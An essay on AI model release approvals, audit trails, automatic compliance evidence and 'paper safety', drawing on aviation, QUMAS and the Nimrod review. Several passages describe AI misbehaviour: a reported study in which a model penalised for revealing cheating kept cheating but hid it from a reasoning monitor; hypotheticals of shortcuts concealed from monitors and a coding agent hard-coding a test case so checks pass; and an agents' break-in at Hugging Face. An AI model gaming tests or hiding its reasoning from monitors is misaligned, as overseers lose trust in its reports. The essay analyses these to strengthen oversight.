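The scope of an approval matters because the same model can do very different jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and permission for one shouldn't count as permission for the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 29 September it added an appendix to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). Approving a model to answer questions is a different decision from approving it to work unattended all day.

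The same change log shows why the evidence needs a version. On 22 September OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Those results may be better evidence, but the people who approved the release can't have relied on them.

Now suppose that on Thursday, two days after the approval, an engineer gives Wren 2 a little more training because it keeps getting dates wrong. The pipeline responds like this:

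1. It hashes the new weights and looks for an approval with the same hash, but finds none.
2. It marks Tuesday's approval "cancelled: weights changed" and blocks the release. It keeps the old record.
3. It reruns the automatic tests. Wren 2 now refuses 981 of the 1,000 malware requests, down from 988.
4. It sends the safety lead both scores, the new failing answers and Tuesday's reasons.
5. The safety lead approves the new version or sends it back.

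The new score still meets the 98 per cent requirement, so a pipeline that renewed approvals automatically would have released the model. But the safety lead accepted 12 particular failures. There are now 19, and nobody has read the new ones.

The servers that run Wren 2 should make the same comparison whenever they load a model, and should not start without a valid approval. Otherwise someone could load different weights after the release check has passed.

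New evidence can cancel an approval even if the model hasn't changed. If Halden discovers that its grader misses malware written in Spanish, the refusal score no longer supports the approval. A cancellation is harder to act on once Wren 2 is on sale. Halden could return to the previous version, but that version may have a worse fault. The approver should therefore decide in advance whether a cancellation means returning to the previous version, restricting the product or starting a 48-hour review.

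Halden could also make its approvals lapse too easily. If correcting a comma in the system prompt cancels an approval, the safety lead will renew ten a week and stop reading them. Halden can list trivial changes that don't cancel an approval, as long as somebody approves the list and keeps it short.

OpenAI already has rules of this kind, but they depend on people noticing the change. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy for managing severe risks, a deployment needs another review if changed conditions make the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document covering its legal duties, provides for an updated report on models under the EU AI Act if, for example, further training materially changes what a model can do. Software can detect that training took place, but a person has to decide whether the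 effect was material. Cancelling the approval after any further training until someone reinstates it would be safer than leaving it in force until someone objects.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and why the benefits justify them, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and this feedback and make the final decision. Once they have approved the report, they send their decision and all of this material to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the Trust don't normally have to approve the report themselves, but they do if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its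 models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the company starts using a much riskier model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, which is a useful practice because few organisations review their own approvals.

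At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the same arrangements, so they were still in force in May 2026.

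Outsiders can't always tell who does the work behind these decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. An approval record with names and roles would show who assessed a given model, whatever the company called the team.

Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a danger threshold only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The framework names several internal councils as examples but doesn't assign the decision to any one of them.

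All three companies publish test results and conclusions, but much less about how they reached a decision. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and gives at least 200 employees the full text. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. It also documents the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Neither company promises to publish objections. The public can therefore learn that somebody with authority approved a model and why the company considers it safe, but not whether the people who knew the model best agreed.

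### What an internal auditor could find out

An internal auditor could see those objections. Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that frontier AI companies set up internal audit departments, as banks and listed companies have done for decades. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, and in principle they can see any record. They can audit the model, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of decision-making as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because companies change their committees less often than their models.

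An auditor can learn a good deal from an approval trail by searching it for decisions that the safety framework stopped or changed, since a framework that never changes anything may be only for show. The clearest public example is OpenAI's handling of Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Astra still came out less than four weeks later, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported restrictions that would also hinder some legitimate security work. The framework seems to have changed the release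 without stopping it.

The framework had less to do with the larger pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (a late stage of training) for its newest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI attributes both pauses to the Astra results and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Dated approval records would help an auditor separate the effects of a rule from those of an accident.

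An auditor should also check whether OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* before the release on 3 September. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, the company still described the revision as future work.

Sometimes a developer changes the rule instead of the decision. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The change may have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but an auditor should count how often a developer loosens a requirement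 after missing it.

The auditor should also look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections. At OpenAI, this would mean comparing each recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group with what the leaders decided, and listing any launches on which the group gave no recommendation. At Anthropic, it would mean tracing what happened to each criticism of a draft Risk Report. A release over an objection isn't necessarily a mistake, because the objector may be wrong, so the auditor should check whether someone with authority answered the objection before the launch. A year of launches with no objections at all would worry me more than a year with several overrides, because people who build dangerous things rarely agree that completely.

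The remaining search is for any difference between the model the company evaluated and the one it deployed. An auditor can compare the hash in the approval with the hash of the model running on randomly chosen servers. This is the easiest search to automate, so it could run every day. It also guards against a weakness that Gomez and colleagues see in audits of decision-making, which can find good procedures on paper while the technical controls fail. Equifax, the American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers got in through a known flaw that it hadn't patched.

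Searches that need people are hard to fit between model releases. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and a frontier developer may have released three major models in that time. Gomez and colleagues also recommend rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, for instance after a company deploys a model without a required safety sign-off. Even these reviews can take up to half the usual time between major releases.

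It is also hard to make auditors independent. Those who come from the safety team may end up checking controls they designed, while outsiders need access to secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders' access can still be limited. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and not on the underlying evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a closer arrangement that is now starting, in which METR and three other organisations work on site under protocols that cover disputes and discussions with employees.

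Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes". It can confirm that the required people approved a Risk Report. Neither the review nor a checkbox on a release page is meant to establish whether their decision was correct. Illinois's independent audits will be more useful if auditors may question the reasons for an approval as well as check that it was given.

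### Two hundred requests a day

Release approvals are rare, and people can prepare for them. Most approvals in software development are small and frequent, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A reviewer who gets 200 requests in an eight-hour day and takes no breaks has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

A reviewer can't read much in 2.4 minutes. Jason Cohen's 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco found that reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually caught fewer defects than average. Cohen's company sold code-review software, but the result is plausible. At 450 lines an hour, a reviewer gets through 18 lines in 2.4 minutes. If the average request changes 100 lines, a day's 200 requests contain 20,000 lines, which would take more than 44 hours to read.

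People tend to follow an AI system's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias. This weakens the obvious remedy of having another AI model read the code first and recommend a decision. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, measured the effect in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. Code reviewers may behave differently, but they have less time per decision and no obvious reason to be immune.

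In that situation a human approval adds little to the AI's recommendation, although the record appears to show two independent checks. Halden could measure how much the approval adds by planting harmful changes in the queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-rays. The pipeline would remove any planted change that a reviewer approved. If a reviewer catches 9 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between a quarter and two-thirds. This estimate is rough and covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, but a reader can learn far more from it about an approval than from the reviewer's name.

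Halden should also ask people for fewer approvals. If fixed rules can safely handle 180 of the 200 requests, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each of the other 20. The records for the 180 should read "approved by rule" and give the rule's version, not the name of a person who never saw them.

The default when nobody answers in time also matters. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An overworked team that follows this rule will stop some harmless work, but if silence counted as approval, it would let some dangerous work continue with no sign of a problem in the log.

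### Dissent on the record

Permanent records may make people less honest. An engineer who thinks a model could get someone killed may worry that a court will read the record, so they may write "some residual concerns remain" and say the rest in private. The company would then have a record of every approval, but not of the most important opinion.

The US Federal Reserve provides good evidence for this worry. In 1993 its interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that less experienced members also conformed more, but came to meetings better prepared and cited more data. Recording discussions seems to make people prepare more and dissent less. Halden's records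 would be internal, which should soften both effects, though employees may be more afraid of their manager reading the records than of researchers reading them years later.

Aviation has dealt with a similar fear by protecting people who report problems. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In Denmark, a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The controllers had evidently known about many more problems than they had been willing to report.

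This reply works better for objections than for approvals. A company has to name its approvers, because somebody has to answer for the decision, but it can still protect the people who object. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates the board every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. Halden's approval record could likewise include an objection and the answer to it without naming the objector.

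In a team of six, however, everyone may recognise who wrote it. A company also can't promise that a court will never see its records, whereas a law protected the Danish controllers. Halden could make objecting less conspicuous by asking every reviewer to write down the strongest argument against release before seeing anyone else's. Some would write something trivial, but a reviewer with a serious worry would no longer have to be the only one to object.

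## What automatic evidence costs and what it buys

Halden's cancelled approvals, planted code changes and written objections all take working time, and so does the pipeline behind them. To find out whether the pipeline saves time overall, Halden has to count more than the time spent building it.

Suppose it takes 130 working days to build. Qualifying the tools, mostly by labelling answers by hand to test the grader, takes another 50 days, so the fixed cost is 180 days. The other costs come back with every release:

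| Cost per release, in working days | By hand | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting results and writing the report | 24 | 6 |
| Keeping links correct | 1 | 4 |
| Rechecking tools | 2 | 3 |
| Running checks, with computing bills converted into days of pay | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewing alerts | 0 | 6 |
| Answering auditors and customers | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 25 |

Handling alerts is the easiest work to overlook, because a company that works by hand gets none. Links and tools also need more attention once people rely on them. Halden could skip most of the tool qualification by having people check everything the tools produce, as the Portuguese aerospace team did, but they would have to repeat those checks at every release.

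### When the pipeline pays for itself

As before, the pipeline breaks even after F/(c − m) releases, where F is the fixed work in days, c the days a release takes by hand and m the days it takes with the pipeline. For Halden, this is now 180/(40 − 25), or 12 releases. Smaller tasks can change this result considerably. If false alarms doubled the time spent on alerts, Halden would save only 9 days per release rather than 15, and would need 20 releases to break even. Nearly half of the saving comes from spending less time answering auditors and customers, so a company that nobody audits would save 8 days per release and need 23 releases.

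The formula assumes that the pipeline never goes out of date, but tests of AI models do. If automating their replacements takes r days a year and the company makes n releases a year, the break-even time in years is:

T = F / (n(c − m) − r)

If the bottom line is zero or less, the company never recovers its money. This table uses Halden's figures, with r either zero or 60 days a year.

| Releases | Break-even if tests never change | Break-even with 60 days of replacement work a year |
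|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 6 months | 7 months |
| Nine a year | 16 months | 2.4 years |
| Four a year | 3 years | Never |
| One every two years | 24 years | Never |

A company that releases every two weeks hardly notices the replacement work, while one that releases every quarter loses its entire saving to it.

Neither formula includes the value of finding a problem early. If a late discovery delays a launch and holds up 20 people for two weeks, Halden loses 200 working days, more than it spent on the pipeline. Avoiding one such delay could justify the project, but Halden can't know in advance whether there will be one to avoid.

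### The upkeep of links

In *An Initial Tracing Activity Model to Balance Tracing Agility and Formalism*, Heindl and Biffl apply the same reasoning to the links between requirements and tests. Links are worth having if making and using them takes less effort than working without them. Heindl and Biffl estimated both efforts for a project at a large Austrian bank to build a web application that tracks missed loan repayments. The project had 124 requirements and 700 test cases, and they assumed 20 changes to the requirements, each affecting six tests.

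| Approach | Hours spent on links in advance | Hours spent on the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links, with new tests for every change | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| A link for every test | 350 | 173 | 523 |
| Links to groups of tests, with detail added when needed | 70 | 325 | 395 |

On these figures, rough links are the best choice, but the calculation has problems. Of the 680 hours for working without links, 560 are for comparing new tests with the 700 old ones, at eight minutes per comparison. That covers only six new tests, but 20 changes would produce 120. Comparing all 120 would take an implausible 11,200 hours, about a year's work for the whole seven-person team. Without the comparisons, working without links would take 120 hours, by far the least time of any option. The second row also counts the six affected tests twice, and correcting this reduces 173 hours to 29. The method is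 useful, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the bank should have used links.

The calculation also leaves out decay, which happens when someone changes a requirement or a test without updating the link between them. Heindl and Biffl include checking and repairing links in their general model, but for the bank they assumed that every link stayed correct. If 2 per cent of 700 links went wrong at each release and nobody repaired them, about 150 would be wrong after 12 releases. Trusting those links could leave people worse off than having no links.

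Software can find many of the links that need attention. *Enabling Continuous Compliance with Product-Repository Integrated Traceability Management Tool* (Yu, 2026) describes a prototype based on two clauses of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The prototype checks that required documents exist, contain the right fields and link to each other. If someone changes a file, the check fails until the file contains a record of a review.

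Yu concludes that such tools mainly save effort on these structural checks, while people still have to judge the content and build the argument for compliance. Yu didn't measure the hours saved, and tested the prototype only on its own files. The review check takes little effort partly because it only looks for a status, a name and a date, which the person who changed the file could type in.

### Three-week sprints at QUMAS

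*Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of a company making this change. The company, QUMAS in Cork, Ireland, made software that drug companies and other life-science businesses used to manage documents, quality and regulatory approvals. Its customers had to satisfy regulators, so they audited QUMAS.

QUMAS had always finished each phase of a project before starting the next. Quality staff reviewed each output but audited releases at most about once a year. People occasionally gathered documents to show how requirements connected to the finished product. Over roughly two years, the company moved to three-week sprints and replaced several separate programs with one connected set of tools.

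A requirement now entered the system as a "story", a short description of something a user needs, which the team divided into tasks. When a developer submitted code for a task, the tools linked the code to the task automatically. Other links led to the design, the code review, the tests, any bug fixes and the version that customers received. A check on every task caught code submitted without a link.

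Every four hours, the tools checked for new code and built a new version if they found any. A typical build ran more than a thousand small tests in 40 to 60 minutes and emailed any failures to the developers.

Quality staff independent of the developers audited every sprint within three days of its end, usually in half a day. They looked for missing links, unfinished tasks and departures from procedure, and wrote a report on the cause of each problem. The problems then went onto the task list for a later sprint. Before a release, the team spent a final sprint preparing the product, and quality staff wouldn't approve it while any issue was open.

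Fitzgerald and colleagues call the regular audits "continuous compliance" and the automatic links "living traceability". Outside auditors visited about once a month. Their audits used to take two days but now took less than one, and often found no problems for QUMAS to address. The product manager and test manager no longer had to attend.

A rough calculation suggests that this was worthwhile. If both managers had sat through every two-day audit, they saved 48 working days a year between them. Seventeen half-day internal audits took each auditor about nine days. But the paper doesn't report how much QUMAS spent on the tools, on training or on the quality staff's time in sprint meetings, so nobody can put the company's real figures into the break-even formula.

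The researchers held six workshops at QUMAS over 15 months, each with two to four participants. They interviewed developers, team leads, the chief executive and other managers, examined the tools and documents, and sent drafts to the company for correction. These methods are good for learning how a process works but weaker for finding out what caused the shorter audits, because QUMAS changed its schedule, tools and internal audits at the same time and the study had no comparison group.

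Two of the four authors worked at QUMAS, which sold compliance software. Its staff therefore knew the rules unusually well and had a commercial interest in showing that compliance could be efficient. Another company might get much less from the same tools.

The paper also doesn't compare the number of product faults before and after the change. An audit may be shorter because the auditor finds the evidence faster, or because a well-organised screen makes the auditor less suspicious. QUMAS's customers welcomed the change, which is encouraging, but they didn't test whether the audits still caught problems.

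### Do links help people change software?

Links are useful for more than audits. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects. Participants had links between requirements and code for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on their programming skills.

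With links, participants were on average 24 per cent faster and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. If "24 per cent faster" means that each task took 24 per cent less time, they produced almost twice as many correct solutions per hour with links as without.

This is stronger evidence than the QUMAS study because the researchers compared work with and without links. In a smaller experiment that also favoured links, Jaber, Sharif and Liu gave five maintenance tasks to 28 people from industry and universities. *A Study on the Effect of Traceability Links in Software Maintenance* (2013) reports that links improved accuracy by 86 per cent.

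Neither result is a net saving, because neither counts the work of making the links, which somebody had already done. Mäder and Egyed's participants were also working on other people's software, where a guide to the code is most useful. The benefit would probably be smaller for a programmer who wrote the code last month, and larger for whoever takes over after that programmer leaves.

Only part of the benefit carries over to Wren 2, which has weights instead of readable code. Halden can still link a falling refusal score to the training run and data that preceded it, which would help an engineer decide where to look.

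### The price of evidence in aviation

GE says recertifying modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million, which suggests there is a lot to save. At that price, a $1 million tool that cut the cost by a tenth would pay for itself after two changes, so automation can be worthwhile even for a company with few releases if each one is expensive enough.

But this figure comes from the contractor, GE, in a press release about a $10.5 million project to make certification faster. GE doesn't explain how it calculated the cost or how much of it went on evidence. If most of the money pays for repeating tests on real hardware, better records will save little of it.

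Independent figures for the cost of DO-178C are hard to find. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, wrote that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, had raised software certification costs by 20 to 40 per cent, but that is a consultant's estimate.

The best independent evidence is an old opinion survey about DO-178B, reported in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999). The FAA commissioned it from a team that deliberately included nobody from the FAA or the manufacturers. The team, which included Nancy Leveson, received answers from 300 people who developed or approved aviation software.

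| Activity | Called the cost substantial | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Checks by a second person | 47% | 82% | 59% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% |
| Condition coverage (Level A only) | 68% | 48% | 24% |

Most respondents thought traceability was expensive but worth it. Nearly all of them used it to confirm that the tests covered every requirement, and 81 per cent used it to work out what a change would affect. This fits the experiments and suggests that most companies would keep many of their traceability links even if regulators stopped asking for them.

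Hayhurst and colleagues also found that companies with many approvals reported lower quality assurance costs than companies with few. They suggest that the busier companies could spread the cost of staff and systems over more projects, which is how the break-even formula works.

Fifty-five per cent of respondents had been required to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes made no difference to safety or maintenance, and most of those updates delayed approval. Automatic records would be most welcome here, although dropping a pointless update takes less work than automating it.

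Condition coverage (for the horn, pairs of tests that differ in one condition) was the least popular activity in the table, and 71 per cent of respondents said it rarely or never found errors. But 21 of the 116 people who had found errors with it said that some were critical to safety. A company that kept only the checks its engineers considered good value might have dropped this one. The average result of a safety check is a poor guide to its worth, because a check that finds nothing for years can then find an error serious enough to justify its whole cost.

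### A good record with several explanations

Aviation software has an excellent safety record. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reported that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, though there had been lesser accidents and incidents. Software had also prevented crashes. Improved ground-warning systems had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

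Aviation software's safety record looks less perfect since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its designers had specified, but the design relied on one sensor at a time. Evidence that code meets its requirements gives little protection when the requirements themselves are dangerous.

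Rushby concludes that DO-178B seems to work, but isn't sure how much of the credit it deserves, because other factors may also contribute. Investigators study every accident, and their findings shape later rules. Aircraft change slowly and resemble each other, so one standard can fit them all. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. FAA-approved engineers also monitor the work throughout, although the companies employ them.

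A company that copied only the paperwork would get none of these other advantages. Comparing similar projects with and without DO-178B could show how much the standard contributes, but nobody is going to build airliners without it to make that comparison.

Regulators want any one catastrophic failure to be so rare that it isn't expected in the lifetime of an aircraft type. Rushby explains the usual target with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 possible catastrophic failures, then each of those 100 failures can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour.

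Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low. The rule that gave Halden a limit of 0.3 per cent after 1,000 perfect answers would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. DO-178B instead calls for evidence that the software is correct, and for more of it at higher levels. Rushby points out that the standard gives no reason why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures.

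A plausible explanation is that each extra check makes it more likely that the software contains no dangerous fault, and software without one will never fail dangerously. Halden can't use this argument, because it already knows that Wren 2 sometimes helps with malware. More records will only improve its estimate of how often that happens.

Rushby also shows how easily a company could lose the benefit of a rule by automating it. Because engineers derive their tests from the requirements, the condition coverage rule does more than make testing thorough. It also forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes unrequested code, such as the horn's muting lines. A tool that generated tests directly from the code might reach the same coverage without doing either. One engineer in the FAA's survey said that knowing about the coverage rule in advance had improved the design, a benefit that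 a count of errors found would not measure.

Safety evidence that takes a lot of work to produce can make products less safe. If a small change takes a year to certify, a company may put off a repair or a better warning system. Making evidence easier to produce would make such improvements easier to release, which may be a stronger reason to automate than saving staff time.

### Which AI developers would save money

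Byproduct evidence probably costs less for companies that release often, run mostly the same checks each time and have to answer to outsiders regularly, but this is unproven as a general rule. The QUMAS study has no full accounts, the experiments on links leave out the cost of making them, and the bank's figures depend on doubtful assumptions.

The AI companies most like QUMAS sell one frequently updated product to many regulated customers. A good example is the advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied, which is rebuilt weekly and audited quarterly. Cloud services seeking certification under FedRAMP 20x are also promising candidates for automatic evidence, because the rules change more slowly than the software. A hospital supplier that updates one scan-reading model every two years is a poor candidate unless each approval is very expensive.

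Developers of the most capable models fall in between. They test many checkpoints and often have large budgets, but also replace their tests often. They should apply the formula to each check separately and count runs instead of releases, because a single break-even figure for the whole pipeline would hide the difference between cheap and expensive checks.

Suppose it takes Halden 10 days to automate its refusal test, and each automatic run saves half a day. Halden recovers the 10 days after 20 runs, which is halfway through training one model with 40 checkpoints. Automating parts of the expert study on waterworks attacks might take 60 days and save 10 days each time the study is run. If the study will be out of date after two uses, Halden would lose 40 days by automating it, and should spend that time on the study itself.

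## When producing records replaces safety work

If cost were the only consideration, Halden should automate its refusal test and leave the waterworks study to people. After a year, it would have thousands of refusal records and perhaps two studies. People at budget meetings would see a chart of refusal results with a new point for each checkpoint, and a bill for the six engineers who worked on the study. The study could then lose its funding even if nobody had decided that waterworks attacks don't matter.

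Drew Rae and David Provan described the general problem in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, training and reports, while the safety of work is how unlikely its operations are to hurt anyone. Safety work can make operations less dangerous, but it also reassures managers, satisfies customers and regulators, and keeps internal procedures going. Rae and Provan argue that an activity can continue for these other reasons even if it prevents no accidents. A company that counts its audits may therefore know very little about how safe its product is.

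At an AI developer, record-keeping can come apart from safety in four ways.

| Failure | How it happens | What it might look like at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what is easy to log | Cheap checks multiply, and people forget the dangers those checks don't cover | Every checkpoint gets 1,000 short malware prompts, and nobody tests tasks that last for hours |
| Optimising the record | A score decides what happens next, so people or training improve the score | Engineers make Wren 2 refuse any message that contains the word "malware" |
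| Treating a passed check as a safety judgement | The limits of a check drop out as its result travels up the company | The board reads "98.8 per cent, pass" as "Wren 2 is safe" |
| Fabrication | Inventing a record costs less than doing the work, and nobody compares the two | Someone uploads the log of a test that never ran |

Only fabrication requires dishonesty. The other three can happen in a company where everyone means well.

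### Measuring what is easy to log

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge safety. When those rates improved, BP took this as a sign that the risk of fires and explosions was also under control. Falls and cuts are common and easy to count, but someone has to inspect a valve that must work once in ten years to know what condition it is in.

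Short malware requests are Halden's equivalent of falls. The team already has the prompts, the grader and the chart, so adding 50 more prompts takes an afternoon, while starting to test long tasks would take weeks. The team therefore keeps adding coverage where it is already good.

Halden can make the imbalance visible by listing the dangers first and then counting the checks for each one. A row with 5,000 refusal tests next to a row with none is hard to overlook. But the list can be skewed in the same way if people only write down dangers they already know how to measure.

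### Optimising the record instead of the system

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as plans to get credit for a task without doing it properly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat in this way on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

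This kind of training reinforces any behavior that avoids the penalty, so it rewards a model equally for no longer taking the shortcut and for no longer writing about it. Suppose Wren 2 takes 100 shortcuts a week and mentions 90 of them, and Halden has a monitor that flags every mention. If a penalty cut the mentions to 60 while the shortcuts continued at the same rate, the monitor would miss 40 shortcuts a week instead of 10, and the drop in flags would look like progress.

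Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. Halden could go against that advice without noticing if its engineers compare five versions of Wren 2 every week and keep the one with the cleanest transcripts. This selects for clean transcripts, and the resulting model may cheat just as often.

### Agents that write the code, the tests and the report

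Companies increasingly give AI agents several jobs in the same project. In *Agile V*, for example, a "Compliance Auditor" agent documents work that other agents helped do. If one agent writes the code, a second tests it and a third reports the results, the record appears to contain three independent contributions.

But all three contributions can share one fault. Suppose agents maintain the landing-gear horn software, and the test at 490 feet keeps failing. The coding agent adds a line that sounds the horn whenever the height is exactly 490. The test passes, and the project accepts the change. The testing agent, which can read the coding agent's work, writes further tests that use only heights the code already handles. The reporting agent writes that all tests passed. This is true, and every log behind it has the right date and hash, but the horn still doesn't sound at 480 feet.

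Agents in such a team aren't independent checks. If three agents each miss one bad change in ten, one in 1,000 gets past all of them when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same changes. Even people who work apart tend to share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification, and each program was run on a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Agents that run on the same model and read each other's work will probably share even more of their mistakes.

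A developer can give the testing agent the requirements but not the coding agent's work, and keep some tests where the coding agent can't read them. Neither step shows that the final report is accurate, so a person or a simple program still has to compare a sample of its claims with the raw output.

### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's safety case as well as the fire. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in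 *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, they focused on completing documents instead of looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* also describes earlier incidents that should have served as warnings. The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

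The danger was a very hot air duct close to places where fuel could collect. The safety case listed this hazard, but the Review found that BAE Systems had presented the work as complete while leaving 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including this one. QinetiQ raised no effective objection. The project team later rated the hazard "tolerable".

A pipeline that automatically rejected any safety case with open hazards would have stopped the handover. It would not have prevented the next step, because someone can close a hazard by typing "tolerable", and the pipeline would then have shown a complete and up-to-date record.

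Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, called the result "paper safety" and listed its causes. One was "archaeological documentary exercises", or piecing together the history of an old design from its paperwork. Byproduct evidence directly remedies that. Other causes were audits that examined only the process, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and prior assumptions of safety, all of which a company can have even if its logs are excellent.

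AI developers make a similar assumption when a new model resembles one they have already released without disaster. The previous model's record is real evidence, but people can easily treat it as a reason to check the new model less carefully. As people repeat that a model passed a test, they also stop mentioning the limits of that result, which could easily have happened with the credit-scoring model's gender check.

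### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the Nimrod team's mistake is built into the method, because asking engineers to support a claim that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, even in honest, competent people. Engineers already try to design safe systems, so Leveson thinks safety specialists add the most by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

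A 1984 psychology experiment offers some support for that remedy. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Their judgements became much less one-sided when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Students reading about the death penalty differ greatly from engineers assessing an aircraft, but the experiment suggests that changing the task works better than reminding people to be objective.

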